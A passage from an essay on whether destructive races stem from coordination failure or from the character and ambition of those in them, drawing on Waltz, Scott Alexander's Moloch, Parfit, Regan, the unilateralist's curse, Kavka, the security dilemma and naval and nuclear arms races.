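Waltz thought human nature explained too little. Europe was at peace in 1910 and at war in 1914, but human nature had not changed. He said that blaming it was like a runner explaining that he lost because he ran too slowly. He also complained that some writers in effect defined good people as those who live in harmony, so saying that good people would have no wars was true by definition but useless. He found many of the practical proposals unrealistic too, such as the psychologist Gordon Allport's idea that delegates to the United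 Nations should pass through a nursery-school playground on the way to their meetings.

A more serious difficulty is that some people may improve while others don't. Waltz illustrated this with an example from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau that also gave the stag hunt its name. Five hungry men agree to trap a stag, and a fifth of it would satisfy each of them. A hare comes within reach of one man, who grabs it, feeds himself and lets the stag escape. He may have been greedy, but even a man who understood that cooperation was better for him in the long run would have to worry that his neighbour might go after the hare. Making him wiser is not enough unless the others become wiser too, and he knows that they have.

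Waltz concluded that lasting peace under anarchy would require every state to be perfect and to stay that way. Even peaceful states may arm because they mistake each other's defences for threats, a problem known as the security dilemma. Improvement in only some states can also make matters worse. Waltz wrote that Hitler became more belligerent as the Western democracies became more inclined to peace. Similarly, if only the careful companies in an industry slow down, the careless ones may gain ground.

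The comparison of 1910 with 1914 also counts against Waltz's own favoured explanation, because Europe had no government above its states in either year. He answers that this anarchy is a "permissive" cause, meaning that wars occur because nothing prevents them. Weaker policing would likewise lead to more bank robberies without making any particular person rob a bank. The immediate causes of each war are the acts of individuals and states, and he calls differences among them crucial. On his account, then, better leaders might prevent a particular war but would not remove the possibility of war.

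*Man, the State and War* has other weaknesses as support for the coordination diagnosis. *Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009) finds conceptual and logical errors in the steps that lead Waltz to anarchy, and traces them partly to the difficulty of combining his three images. Some pairs of states, like Norway and Sweden, also stay at peace under anarchy. And world government, the obvious cure for anarchy, is no easier to achieve than moral improvement. Waltz thought the logical case for it might be unassailable, but he considered it unattainable in practice.

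### Moloch

Many people who work on AI know these arguments through *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the American blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch was an ancient god said to receive child sacrifices, and in a poem by Allen Ginsberg he stands for everything monstrous about modern civilisation. Alexander uses the name for destructive systems that nobody designed or controls. He lists fourteen examples, including arms races, polluted fish farms, cancer and scientific journals that can't adopt better standards.

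Alexander also imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must unite to kill anybody who breaks, criticises or fails to enforce either rule. Everyone, including the leaders, hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. This is a coordination failure in the narrow sense, because if everyone stopped at once, no one would have a reason to start again.

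In most of his examples, competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. A factory owner might like to pay his workers more, but then his prices would rise and cheaper rivals would bankrupt him. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest must copy them or go under. The competitors end up where they started relative to each other, but without the thing they gave up. This is another reason to think that better actors would change little, since competition would remove them.

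Alexander thinks four things keep competitors from sacrificing everything: coordination, spare resources, physical limits, and the need to please customers, workers and voters. He expects technology to weaken the last three. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, calls Alexander's essay one of this century's most influential pieces of writing for AI researchers. He reads it as implying that, in the long run, the only escape from a contest among many powers is for one power to take over. A well-meaning competitor who believed this would have a reason to try to win the race. But Alexander's examples of coordination include guilds, social codes and friendships, none of which needs a single ruler.

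Grouping so many cases under one name hides differences that affect how to solve them. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* objects that the examples have little in common beyond being collective action problems, and argues that Alexander's summaries describe something more specific, a contest in which the unscrupulous replace the scrupulous. Citizens of the electric-shock country, for example, need only a safe way to stop together, but the factory owner needs a rule that keeps punishing rivals who cut wages.

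Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95 percent selfish. That much concern for others would not directly stop the ten herders from overgrazing, since each would hold back only if he gave his neighbours' losses about 44 percent of the weight he gives his own.

A little unselfishness could help much more if the herders already had a rule against extra animals. Suppose that reporting an offender gets the extra animal removed but causes the reporter trouble equal to a loss of 2.2. The reporter gains only 2 from the removal, so a wholly selfish herder keeps quiet. The other herders gain 8 in total, because the eight bystanders gain 2 each and the offender loses 8. A herder who gives that total a weight of 5 percent values the removal at 2.4 and makes the report. In this example, the animal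 is removed only if the herders have both the rule and a small improvement in character.

### Change the people, then change the incentives

The numbered argument leads to a two-part test. The first part puts wiser and kinder people in the same positions with the same incentives. The second keeps the original people but changes what they gain or lose by racing.

| Change | If the destruction continues | If the destruction stops |
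|---|---|---|
| Better people, same incentives | The situation is enough to cause it, as the coordination diagnosis predicts | The character or aims of the earlier people were part of the cause |
| Same people, different incentives | The new incentives are too weak, or people misjudge them or evade them | The old incentives were part of the cause |

The clearest support for the coordination diagnosis would be a race that continued when better people took over but stopped when the incentives improved. The opposite results would favour a diagnosis based on character or aims. But sometimes either change would work. Sufficiently kind herders would not add extra animals to the pasture, and neither would selfish herders charged 9 for each one, since the charge turns a gain of 8 into a loss of 1. In such a case both diagnoses identify a real cause, and the practical question is which change is easier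 to make.

The test's result depends on how many people are replaced and who knows about it. One trustworthy newcomer among four reckless competitors may achieve nothing. If all five are trustworthy but don't know it about each other, they may keep racing out of fear. If they do know it, the race can stop in an assurance game with the payoffs unchanged, but in a prisoner's dilemma that knowledge alone would not be enough.

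The test alone can't separate immaturity from ambition, because a race might stop if the people in it were replaced with either wiser or less ambitious ones. Heavy enough penalties would also deter nearly anyone, whatever their motives. So it helps to ask whether the original actors would have accepted the new incentives. Players in a deadlock would not. The hockey players voted for their rule, which suggests that they had never wanted to play without helmets.

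Real events rarely fit the test exactly. When a company replaces its chief executive, its finances and its rivals are usually changing too. The board also picks the successor, and directors who want growth will not knowingly appoint someone who plans to give it up. So the incentives that shape how executives behave also help determine who becomes one.

### Who built the trap?

Competitors help create the incentives that the numbered argument treats as fixed. In Crowe's example of captured agencies, industries pressure the officials who are supposed to restrain them and eventually supply the agencies' staff. A company can lobby against a safety law and then cite the lack of one as its reason for not slowing down. An executive who promises investors that his firm will be first makes coming second more damaging for the firm, and if he also calls a foreign country an enemy to be beaten, he gives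 its government more reason to race. For people like this, "We are trapped" can be a convenient excuse, because every competitor can blame all the others.

The best reply is to distinguish how people behave without a rule from how they behave when someone proposes one. A competitor who holds back alone may lose a great deal and accomplish nothing. A rule that binds everyone doesn't put him at the same disadvantage, because his rivals have to hold back too. A hockey player who skates without a helmet but votes to make helmets compulsory is being consistent. If he campaigns against the rule while complaining about the disadvantage of being the only one in a helmet, he is helping to preserve the problem he complains about. Coordination failure can therefore excuse competitors for racing when there is no rule, but not for blocking one.

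Making a rule takes effort, however, and each competitor would like the others to make it. When all ten herders add an animal, each ends up 10 worse off, so a rule that prevented this would be worth 100 to the group. If setting it up took effort equivalent to a loss of 8, one selfish herder could do it alone and still come out 2 ahead. If it took 50, nobody would do it alone, and at least six would have to contribute for each to gain. Someone has to organise them, perhaps at a personal loss, so public spirit could make a difference even among people whose incentives are otherwise to blame. The excuse of being trapped is weakest for the largest competitors, who can contribute more of that effort and have the most influence over the rules.

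## Would morally perfect people still fail to cooperate?

The prisoner's dilemma disappears if players care enough about each other. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who races instead of holding back always gains 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 3. If the other player holds back, the racer goes from 3 to 4 and the other falls from 3 to 0. If the other player races, the racer goes from 0 to 1 and the other falls from 4 to 1. Now suppose a player values each unit of the other's payoff at *w* units of their own. Racing changes the total they care about by 1 − 3*w*, which is negative when *w* is above one third. Such a player does best to hold back whatever the other does, even without a treaty, promise or trust.

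The ten herders are in the same position, and their threshold is four ninths, as shown earlier. A herder above that threshold does not have to guess what the others will do, because each extra animal does the same damage no matter how many there are.

This is the best argument for the immaturity diagnosis, because neither threshold requires moral perfection. A player can care almost three times as much about himself as about his rival and still hold back, and a herder can do the same while caring twice as much about himself as about each neighbour. These two examples therefore don't show that even very good people would be trapped.

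In other games, even perfect concern for the other player doesn't guarantee cooperation. One is the version of the stag hunt in which a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does. Suppose both hunters care about each other exactly as much as about themselves, so that each looks only at the total. Two stag hunters get 8 between them, two hare hunters get 6, and one of each gets 3. If one hunter is going after a hare, the other should too, since that raises their total from 3 to 6. They still need some trust, but less than selfish hunters do. Hunting the stag is now the better choice if the partner is more than 37.5% likely to do the same, where a selfish hunter needed 75%. In deadlock, only concern for people outside the game could stop the race, since racing together gives the pair 6 and restraining together gives them 4.

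### Good parents and good lawyers

Admirable motives can also lead people to fall below the thresholds. Most people think parents ought to protect their own child from harm even if they could instead spare a stranger's child a somewhat greater harm. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, showed that if all parents do this, all their children can end up worse off.

In his simplest case, two parents cannot communicate, and each can save either their own child from a harm of 10 or the other's child from a harm of 12. Each child suffers 12 if both parents protect their own, but only 10 if each protects the other's. A parent would protect the other's child only if they gave that child more than five sixths of the weight they give their own. Ordinary morality does not require that, so by its standards two parents who each protect their own child have behaved perfectly.

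Parfit thought such cases were rare with two people but common with many. Poor fishermen who each take a little more to feed their children can ruin the fishery for all of them. Most governments believe they should put their own citizens first, which can leave every country's citizens worse off. Parfit also imagined the two prisoners in the original story leaving the choice to their lawyers. If each lawyer faithfully puts his own client first, both clients do worse than if neither lawyer had. "The problem comes from the giving of priority," Parfit wrote, and it makes no difference whether people give priority to themselves or to somebody else.

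Like a lawyer, a minister or company director has the job of looking after particular people. Such a person can join a race without being selfish, and a more conscientious one may be more likely to do so. Replacing bad leaders with better ones therefore might not prevent a race.

Parfit proposed revising ordinary morality so that each person ought to contribute to a shared good if they believe that enough others will. He defined "enough" as the smallest number of contributors for whom the scheme is better than no scheme. For the ten herders, that number is six. If six hold back and four add an animal each, each of the six loses 8, which is less than the 10 that everyone loses when all ten add one. If only five hold back, each of them loses 10, so they do no better than they would with no scheme.

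Even then, love for his own children gives the sixth herder no reason to hold back, because he would lose 8 by holding back and break even by adding an animal. So on Parfit's view, he needs a moral principle as well as affection. What the principle requires also depends on what he believes about the other five, so a herder who accepts it may still add an animal if he expects too few of them to hold back.

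Parfit did not want parents to become impartial in everything. In his most extreme case, two strangers have four children each, all in mortal danger, and each parent can save either one of their own or three of the other's. Loving parents may find it impossible to let their own child die, so they save two children when they could have saved six. He thought it better on the whole that parents go on loving their children in this way, even though fewer children would be saved in such cases. But he thought governments ought to be able to stop putting their own citizens first when that would be better for the citizens of every country involved.

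If the parents can talk to each other, ordinary morality is enough. Each can promise to protect the other's child if the other promises the same. Making this promise is the best thing a parent can do for their own child, and honesty then requires them to keep it. Selfish players in a prisoner's dilemma can't use this solution, since each gains by breaking a promise the other believes, and honest people can't use it if they have no way to communicate.

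One could object that morality is a guide for individuals, so a moral theory isn't at fault if people who follow it do badly as a group. Parfit replied that most accounts treat morality as a code for everyone, and that even those who reject this should admit that ignoring what people do together is a mistake. Whether or not ordinary morality needs revising, most decent people live by it now, and it does not protect them from this kind of failure.

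### Two buttons

If divided loyalties were the only obstacle to cooperation, impartial people would overcome it. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, tested this with two characters, Whiff and Poof, who care only about making the world as good as possible. Each has a button, and neither can influence what the other does. If both push, the world is worth 10 units. If neither pushes, it is worth 6. If only one pushes, it is worth nothing.

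Suppose neither pushes. Each has done the right thing by his own standards, given what the other did, because pushing alone would have turned 6 into 0. Yet together they could have achieved 4 units more. This is a coordination failure in the narrow sense, between two people who are not selfish, have no divided loyalties and have nothing to disagree about.

Regan shows only that when everyone follows the rule "do whatever has the best results", the best result is possible but not guaranteed. If both push, each is also doing his best, so the pair can still reach 10.

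Many readers will feel that Whiff and Poof should obviously push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie took a similar view of a similar example, arguing that two rational people of goodwill who know this about each other will act as if they had agreed beforehand. Regan answered that this may well be sensible, but it does not follow from the principle the two are supposed to be acting on. If Poof doesn't find it obvious and leaves his button alone, Whiff ought to leave his alone too.

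Most real pairs would probably push. Pushing is the better bet for Whiff if he thinks Poof is more than 37.5% likely to push, so an estimate of 50% is enough.

Cooperation is harder in larger groups, even among people who want to do good. In *Doing Our “Best”?*, Hayward tells the story of Henry, a graduate who wants to do as much good as he can. Political reform would do the most good, but only if many people work for it, and Henry can't count on others to join him. So he takes a well-paid job and gives to charity. Then he realises that his equally idealistic friends have made the same calculation, and that together they could have won the reform.

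Suppose there are ten of them. Each can do 1 unit of good through charity, or join a campaign that does 30 units if all ten take part and nothing otherwise. If Henry treats each friend as a coin toss, the chance that all nine join is 1 in 512, so joining does an expected 0.06 units of good, compared with 1 for charity. The campaign is the better choice only if he thinks each friend is at least about 69% likely to join. If they all reason like Henry, they do 10 units of good instead of 30.

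### Reasoning as "we"

Some writers reply that Henry and his friends are good enough but make a mistake in their reasoning. The American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that rational people facing the same problem should expect to reach the same answer, an idea he called superrationality. In a passage quoted in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, he writes that if reasoning leads him to cooperate, "it will guide everyone" to do so. Two such people in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same choice. They can either both restrain and get 3 or both race and get 1, so they restrain. Whiff and Poof would both push for the same reason.

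Hofstadter's argument for cooperation doesn't depend on good character. His players can be completely selfish, but they must reason alike and know that they do. When he put a prisoner's dilemma to twenty friends in 1983, fourteen defected. A superrational player who cooperates with defectors gets exploited.

Reasoning alike can even be a handicap. In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, Hofstadter (1985) imagines an oil trillionaire writing to twenty leading rational thinkers. One of them can win a fortune by replying, but only if none of the others replies. If they all reach the same answer, either everyone replies or nobody does, and no one wins. Without communicating, their best strategy is for each to reply with a probability of one in twenty, which produces exactly one reply about 38% of the time. They would do better if someone could write to all twenty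 and name a winner.

In team reasoning, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden helped develop, each person asks "What should we do?" and then does their part. This doesn't require people to be copies of one another. By this reasoning, Whiff and Poof should clearly push, and Henry and his friends should campaign.

Hayward finds that this moves the problem up a level, because team reasoning gives the best results only if enough other people also reason as a team. If Whiff pushes because of team reasoning and Poof doesn't push, the result is 0, and Whiff would have done more good by not pushing. Regan's solution guards against this by having each person first find out who else is willing and able to cooperate, and then do their part in the best plan for that group, taking everyone else's behaviour as given. But people can't work out who is in the group from goodwill alone.

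Hayward concludes that even altruists need norms and institutions to mark out where they should cooperate by default. He denies that these are merely "an overlay, to make up for the failings of agents". A defender of the immaturity diagnosis could plausibly answer that learning to think as "we" is part of growing up. But people would still need to be able to rely on each other to think this way, which makes it closer to collective maturity than to a personal virtue.

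### One optimist is enough

Whiff and Poof know what their buttons do. When altruists have to estimate the effects of an action, the group can do harm just because any one of them is free to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give an example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, but it might also help someone build a weapon. Most of the team think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

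Economists know a similar problem from auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everyone else there thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the person who goes ahead with a risky project tends to be the one who most overestimated its value.

In the simplest model, an action has a true value for the world, and each person's estimate of it equals that value plus a random error. The errors are independent, follow a bell curve and average zero. Each person acts if their estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the error below zero, each person has a probability *p* of about 16% of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The probability that at least one of *N* people acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

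| People able to act | Chance that someone wrongly acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. As the group grows, the average estimate gets more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, gets less accurate. Bostrom and colleagues mention Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits on his Australian estate in 1859. Many other people could have introduced them but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

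The same arithmetic applies when any one person can block something good. Suppose ten governments must all ratify a treaty that would benefit the world. Each estimates the benefit independently, with a standard error as large as the benefit itself. Each wants what is best for the world and refuses only if it estimates that the treaty would do more harm than good. There is an 82% chance that at least one will refuse. A failed treaty therefore doesn't prove that a government was protecting its own interests, although real governments do use vetoes that way.

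The remedies don't require anyone to become kinder. If the five people in the table decide by majority vote, they make the mistake about 3% of the time instead of 58%. If they cannot communicate, each can require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting, since being the only one to act would mean everyone else had judged the idea worse. In one version of the model, the best threshold for a group of four is one standard deviation above zero. With that threshold, at least one of the four carries out the harmful action about 9% of the time instead of 50%, and at least one still carries out an equally beneficial action 94% of the time.

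This kind of humility could count as a virtue, and the more of it people have, the less the unilateralist's curse affects them. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes the common belief that the curse affects agents no matter how they reason. But a humble person still needs to know roughly how many others could act, and whether they are being equally careful.

Too much deference can also do harm. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak, but the public might not have, so the result would have depended on who got a vote. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a good deal of progress seems to have come from people who defied their contemporaries. They suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and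 that people in the past were often so deferential that the curse did some good by offsetting this. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* is more skeptical, and notes that people often cite the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

### Angels who will not give way

In all these cases people agree on what a good result would be, but Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, considers people who disagree about it. James Madison wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Kavka argues that Madison was wrong, because angels would still have limited minds and incomplete evidence. They can disagree about how far a moral principle extends, what a moral term means, or how a principle applies to a particular case.

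Most such disputes would end in compromise, but some angels may care more about the principle at stake than about reaching an agreement. Kavka called someone who will settle only on his own terms an uncompromiser. An uncompromiser gets his way when he meets an angel who values peace above everything. Others see that his approach works and adopt it, until the whole population is stuck in disputes that nobody will settle. Kavka called this decline inevitable and thought only a government with the power to enforce settlements could prevent it.

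Caring about the other person helps little here. Suppose that winning outright is worth 4 to an angel, a compromise 3, an unresolved dispute 1, and giving way 0. These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, where giving the other player's payoff a weight of more than a third was enough to end the race. But here the opponent's gain is the victory of a principle the angel believes is wrong, and the angel can wish his opponent well in every other respect without giving that gain any weight.

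"Inevitable" is too strong, though, because the decline depends on how bad an unresolved dispute is. If an unresolved dispute were worse than giving way, with a payoff of −2 for example, compromisers would do better than uncompromisers whenever uncompromisers were common. The population would then settle at about two thirds compromisers. Kavka's argument is therefore stronger for disputes that people can live with for years than for those that would ruin both sides.

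### Good people without a government

Philosophers sometimes called ideal anarchists, including G. A. Cohen, Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman, reply that truly good people would settle all this without force. Cohen, a socialist, asked readers to picture friends on a camping trip who share their equipment and do their part without anyone making them. Brennan and Freiman adapt the example in *Why not anarchism?*. Their campers start out with no one in charge and no need for a leader. They appoint guards with sharp sticks only when one camper stops trusting the others to do their share. After an accusation of theft, the campers split into factions that compete for control of the sticks.

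Brennan and Freiman doubt that Kavka's uncompromisers are angels. A good person who noticed that others had to set up a government to restrain him would take it as a sign that he was behaving badly, and stop. They also point to ways of settling disputes without force. Baseball players and their teams take salary disputes to private arbitrators, and someone who wants to nap in his hammock can pay his neighbour to give up noisy woodworking. And if the uncompromisers are as stubborn as Kavka says, a government gives them something more dangerous to fight over, because whoever controls it can impose their principles on everyone else.

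Kavka had anticipated the point about arbitration. Angels who rank some other value above keeping a promise will either refuse to be bound or break their word when that value is at stake. Forcing them to comply would amount to government. The disagreement is therefore about whether a morally perfect person could ever put a principle above peaceful agreement. Few people would rule that out, since refusing to accept an arbitrator's ruling in favour of slavery would not make someone seem less good.

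Trust is a separate problem, and the political philosopher John Rawls thought it would make a state necessary even among just people. A just person is willing to do his share if others do theirs, but in a large society he can't tell whether they are. Brennan and Freiman suggest solving this with a contract. For example, to drain a meadow for $100,000, an organiser asks a thousand people for $100 each and promises that if the total falls short, everyone who paid will get a refund plus $10. Anyone who pays then ends up with either a drained meadow or an extra $10. Someone who expects the target to be met without him can still free-ride by keeping his $100, but Brennan and Freiman answer that just people don't want to do that.

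They also doubt that good people would stay ignorant of one another's goodness for long, since it would be strange if everyone were just and nobody noticed. *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?* likewise argues that morally perfect people would recognise each other and settle their blameless disagreements peacefully: "No termites? No need for exterminators." Brennan and Freiman compare this knowledge to everyone's knowledge that other people are mortal. The comparison is weak because people can see each other die, whereas a just person who pays his share looks the same from the outside as a selfish one who is protecting his reputation. Years of acquaintance in a village might reveal the difference, but strangers and rival governments have much less evidence.

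*Skepticism about Unconstrained Utopianism* criticises Cohen and Brennan for theorising about morally perfect people when real people aren't like that. Imagining such people is indeed of limited use for designing institutions, but it is more useful for checking claims about causes. If a failure would also occur among morally perfect people, bad character can't be a necessary part of the explanation.

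### How much good character can do

People of good character can avoid the failures in which each person's choice harms others more than it benefits the person choosing, including the herders' overgrazing and the standard prisoner's dilemma. According to the coordination diagnosis, better people in the same position would face the same choice. That is false for these cases, but it remains true when the better people have duties to different groups, can't tell what the others will do, misjudge the consequences, or disagree about what is right.

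Because these people are good, they need ways to coordinate but not punishment. Parfit's parents need a chance to exchange promises, Whiff and Poof need one message, and the scientists with the dangerous virus need a vote. Even Brennan and Freiman, who want no state, say that a good society would have institutions, and their own solutions include contracts, arbitrators and rules. They agree with Kavka that good people would need to organise, but disagree with him about whether such people would ever have to be forced to comply.

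Larger groups need more organising. Two well-meaning people who can each release a dangerous discovery will probably avoid doing so even if they don't organise, but in a group of ten, it is more likely than not that at least one will release it. Making all ten kinder would not lower those odds.

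## Arms races: fear, ambition or bad leaders

A government risks more than a herder does by trusting the wrong neighbour, because it may lose its country rather than some grass. Governments therefore have good reason to prepare for an attack, but their preparations can frighten neighbours who meant no harm.

### How self-defence becomes a race

The political scientist John Herz named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He thought it arose wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them. It develops in steps:

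1. Each group worries that another might attack or dominate it.
2. It gathers power to protect itself.
3. The others feel less safe and prepare for the worst.
4. Their preparations make the first group less safe, so it gathers still more power.

Herz called this a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". Nobody in it has to want conquest.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis compared states with householders. A householder can put bars on his windows without alarming his neighbours, but states have fewer harmless ways to protect themselves. Between the world wars, the British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure". He may have been sincere, but a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also cut off another country's trade and raid its coast.

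Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author ranked the outcomes much as a game theorist would. If only Britain built a railway, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. He concluded that Britain should build but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither country would. An agreement not to build might have saved both the expense, but nobody who read only this memorandum would have thought of proposing one. This omission was a failure of foresight as well as a product of the situation.

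Fear can also make a satisfied state expand. To protect India, Britain guarded the approaches to it, and then the approaches to those. Arthur Balfour, another prime minister, complained that every few years he found a new sphere to defend, and that the "gateways" kept moving further from India. To a neighbour, this would have looked just like ambition. Even a neighbour who believed the present government was peaceful would have to worry about the next one, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

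The more a state would lose by trusting wrongly, the more trust it needs before it restrains itself. In the assurance game used earlier, a player who restrains alone gets 0 and should restrain if the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If a state is large and well protected, so that restraining alone is worth 0.5, the threshold falls to about 33%. If it is so exposed that restraining alone is worth −3, the threshold rises to 80%. Jervis cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union take a temporary lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe, so the two sides could disagree about the programme even if they trusted Moscow equally little.

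### Weapons that look alike

The dilemma is worse when the weapons a country needs for defence are also the ones it would use to invade. A country that relies on fortresses and fixed guns can defend itself without threatening anyone, because they cannot cross a border. If the best defence is a force of tanks, peaceful and aggressive countries will both buy them. Their neighbours then have more tanks to worry about and cannot tell from the purchase which kind of country they are dealing with.

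When the weapons differ, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they buy. They also get a warning when a neighbour begins to buy the other kind, so they need not keep large forces ready all the time. And they can agree to ban the weapons that are mainly useful for attack. Jervis thought that a clear difference came close to abolishing the security dilemma, though it would not stop a state that really wanted to attack. He combined this with a separate question, whether attacking is easier than defending:

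| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma remains, but arming adds more to a state's own safety than it takes from its neighbour's. |
| Weapons differ | Peaceful states can show what they are, but aggression may still pay. | The safest case. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors give themselves away. |

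It is often difficult to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in disarmament talks between the wars, said that the answer depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its troops. Small differences in quantity can also matter. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70 percent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and the Americans offered 60. A Japanese spokesman said that the lower ratio would make an American attack possible, so the Japanese would suspect the Americans of wanting to keep that option.

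Nuclear weapons reverse some of these labels. If neither side can protect its cities, neither can attack without being destroyed in return. A missile shield would therefore be threatening, because the side that had it could strike first and survive the retaliation. Submarine missiles are less threatening than they seem. In the 1970s they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were little use for hunting the other side's submarines, so one side could build more without putting the other side's at risk.

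Leaders' beliefs about weapons can matter more than what the weapons can do. Before 1914, European leaders thought attack had a large advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces, so they behaved as if they were in the most dangerous case. Jervis thinks they would have been in the safest case if they had understood the technology of the time, which favoured the defender. Their mistake was neither selfish nor impulsive, and better generals might have corrected it without changing anyone's incentives.

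### If nobody wants more, what is there to fear?

Randall Schweller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, made the strongest case for blaming ambition in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996). Neorealists follow Waltz in explaining conflict by the absence of a government above states. That absence may leave a state free to attack its neighbours, but it does not give the state a reason to. Schweller objected that many neorealists also assume states want only to keep what they have, so they cannot explain what states are afraid of. He argued that in a world that had never known crime, nobody would have any use for the idea of security.

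Against defenders of the security dilemma, he argued that a serious conflict needs states that want more than they have, or at least a real possibility that such states exist. If some state does want its neighbours' territory, the neighbours face a real threat and are right to arm. If no state does, their fear is a mistake that can be corrected.

The 1930s fit this argument well. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what more weapons could be for. His reasoning was sound. A treaty that gave every country perfect security would not have satisfied Hitler, who wanted other countries' land.

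The best answer to Schweller is that a state can fear an aggressor even when it does not face one. With the payoffs of the assurance game, two peaceful states will race if each thinks the other is more likely than not to be an aggressor. If they are as exposed as the state with the 80% threshold, they will race if each thinks there is a 25% chance. They may be mistaken, but each would need a way to find that out before it could safely disarm.

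In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd examined how often such mistakes should happen. In his models, two states that want only security can end up in a race because neither trusts the other, but a race is much more likely to include a state that wants to expand. Suppose 40% of states want only security and rivals are paired at random. Both rivals want only security in just 16% of pairs. If the share were 90%, both would want only security in 81% of pairs, but those states would have good reason to trust each other and would not race. Races between two states that want only security are most common when most states are peaceful but very vulnerable. If 75% of states want only security, but each must be 80% sure that its rival does too before it holds back, every pair races, including the 56% in which both want only security.

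Kydd concluded that the Cold War was probably not a tragedy of this kind. He thinks the United States initially wanted security and was fairly trusting, while the Soviet Union was suspicious and possibly expansionist. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, argues that states can survive with many different policies, so the need to survive cannot explain reckless aggression like Russia's war on Ukraine. He thinks competition favours states that expand, and that leading powers compete harder than their security requires. If so, the states with the most influence over world politics would be unusually ambitious, even if most states are content with what they have.

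### Tirpitz's battleships

Germany's naval laws of 1898 and 1900 started the construction of a large battle fleet under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the naval office. He thought a strong enough German fleet, though smaller than the Royal Navy, could do enough damage even in defeat to leave Britain weaker than France and Russia. He expected Britain to make concessions rather than risk that. Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted colonies and a leading role in world affairs, and the fleet was supposed to help him get them.

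British ministers thought their country's survival was at stake. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis calls the British position half correct, because the German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel. Some Germans also feared that the Royal Navy would sink their fleet in harbour before it was ready, much as it had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 to take Denmark's fleet.

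In 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to explore an agreement on naval limits. The Germans wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a war on the continent, and the British refused to leave France exposed. Winston Churchill, who ran the Royal Navy, later proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start a new battleship. Germany's refusal looks like the behaviour of a player in a deadlock, who rejects shared restraint even when it is offered. But the holiday would also have preserved Britain's lead, so a Germany that cared only about protecting its trade might have refused it too.

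The naval race between Britain and Germany slowed before the First World War without a treaty. Russia was rebuilding its army, and from 1912 Germany spent more of its money on its own army. By 1914 Britain was well ahead at sea.

The evidence suggests that ambition started this race and that fear drove Britain's response. As Oye's mixed game predicts, one ambitious player was enough to start it. Wilhelm's character gives the immaturity diagnosis some support, since he was vain, loved warships and resented his British relatives. But Tirpitz was patient, and his building plan stretched over about two decades. His mistake was to assume that Britain would stay on bad terms with France and Russia. Britain settled its main disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, partly because his fleet alarmed it.

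### The bomb after Germany dropped out

Fear was the original reason for the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, had moral doubts about such a weapon, but in 1939 he decided that if Hitler might get one, the only protection would be for the Allies to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He moved to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos early in 1944.

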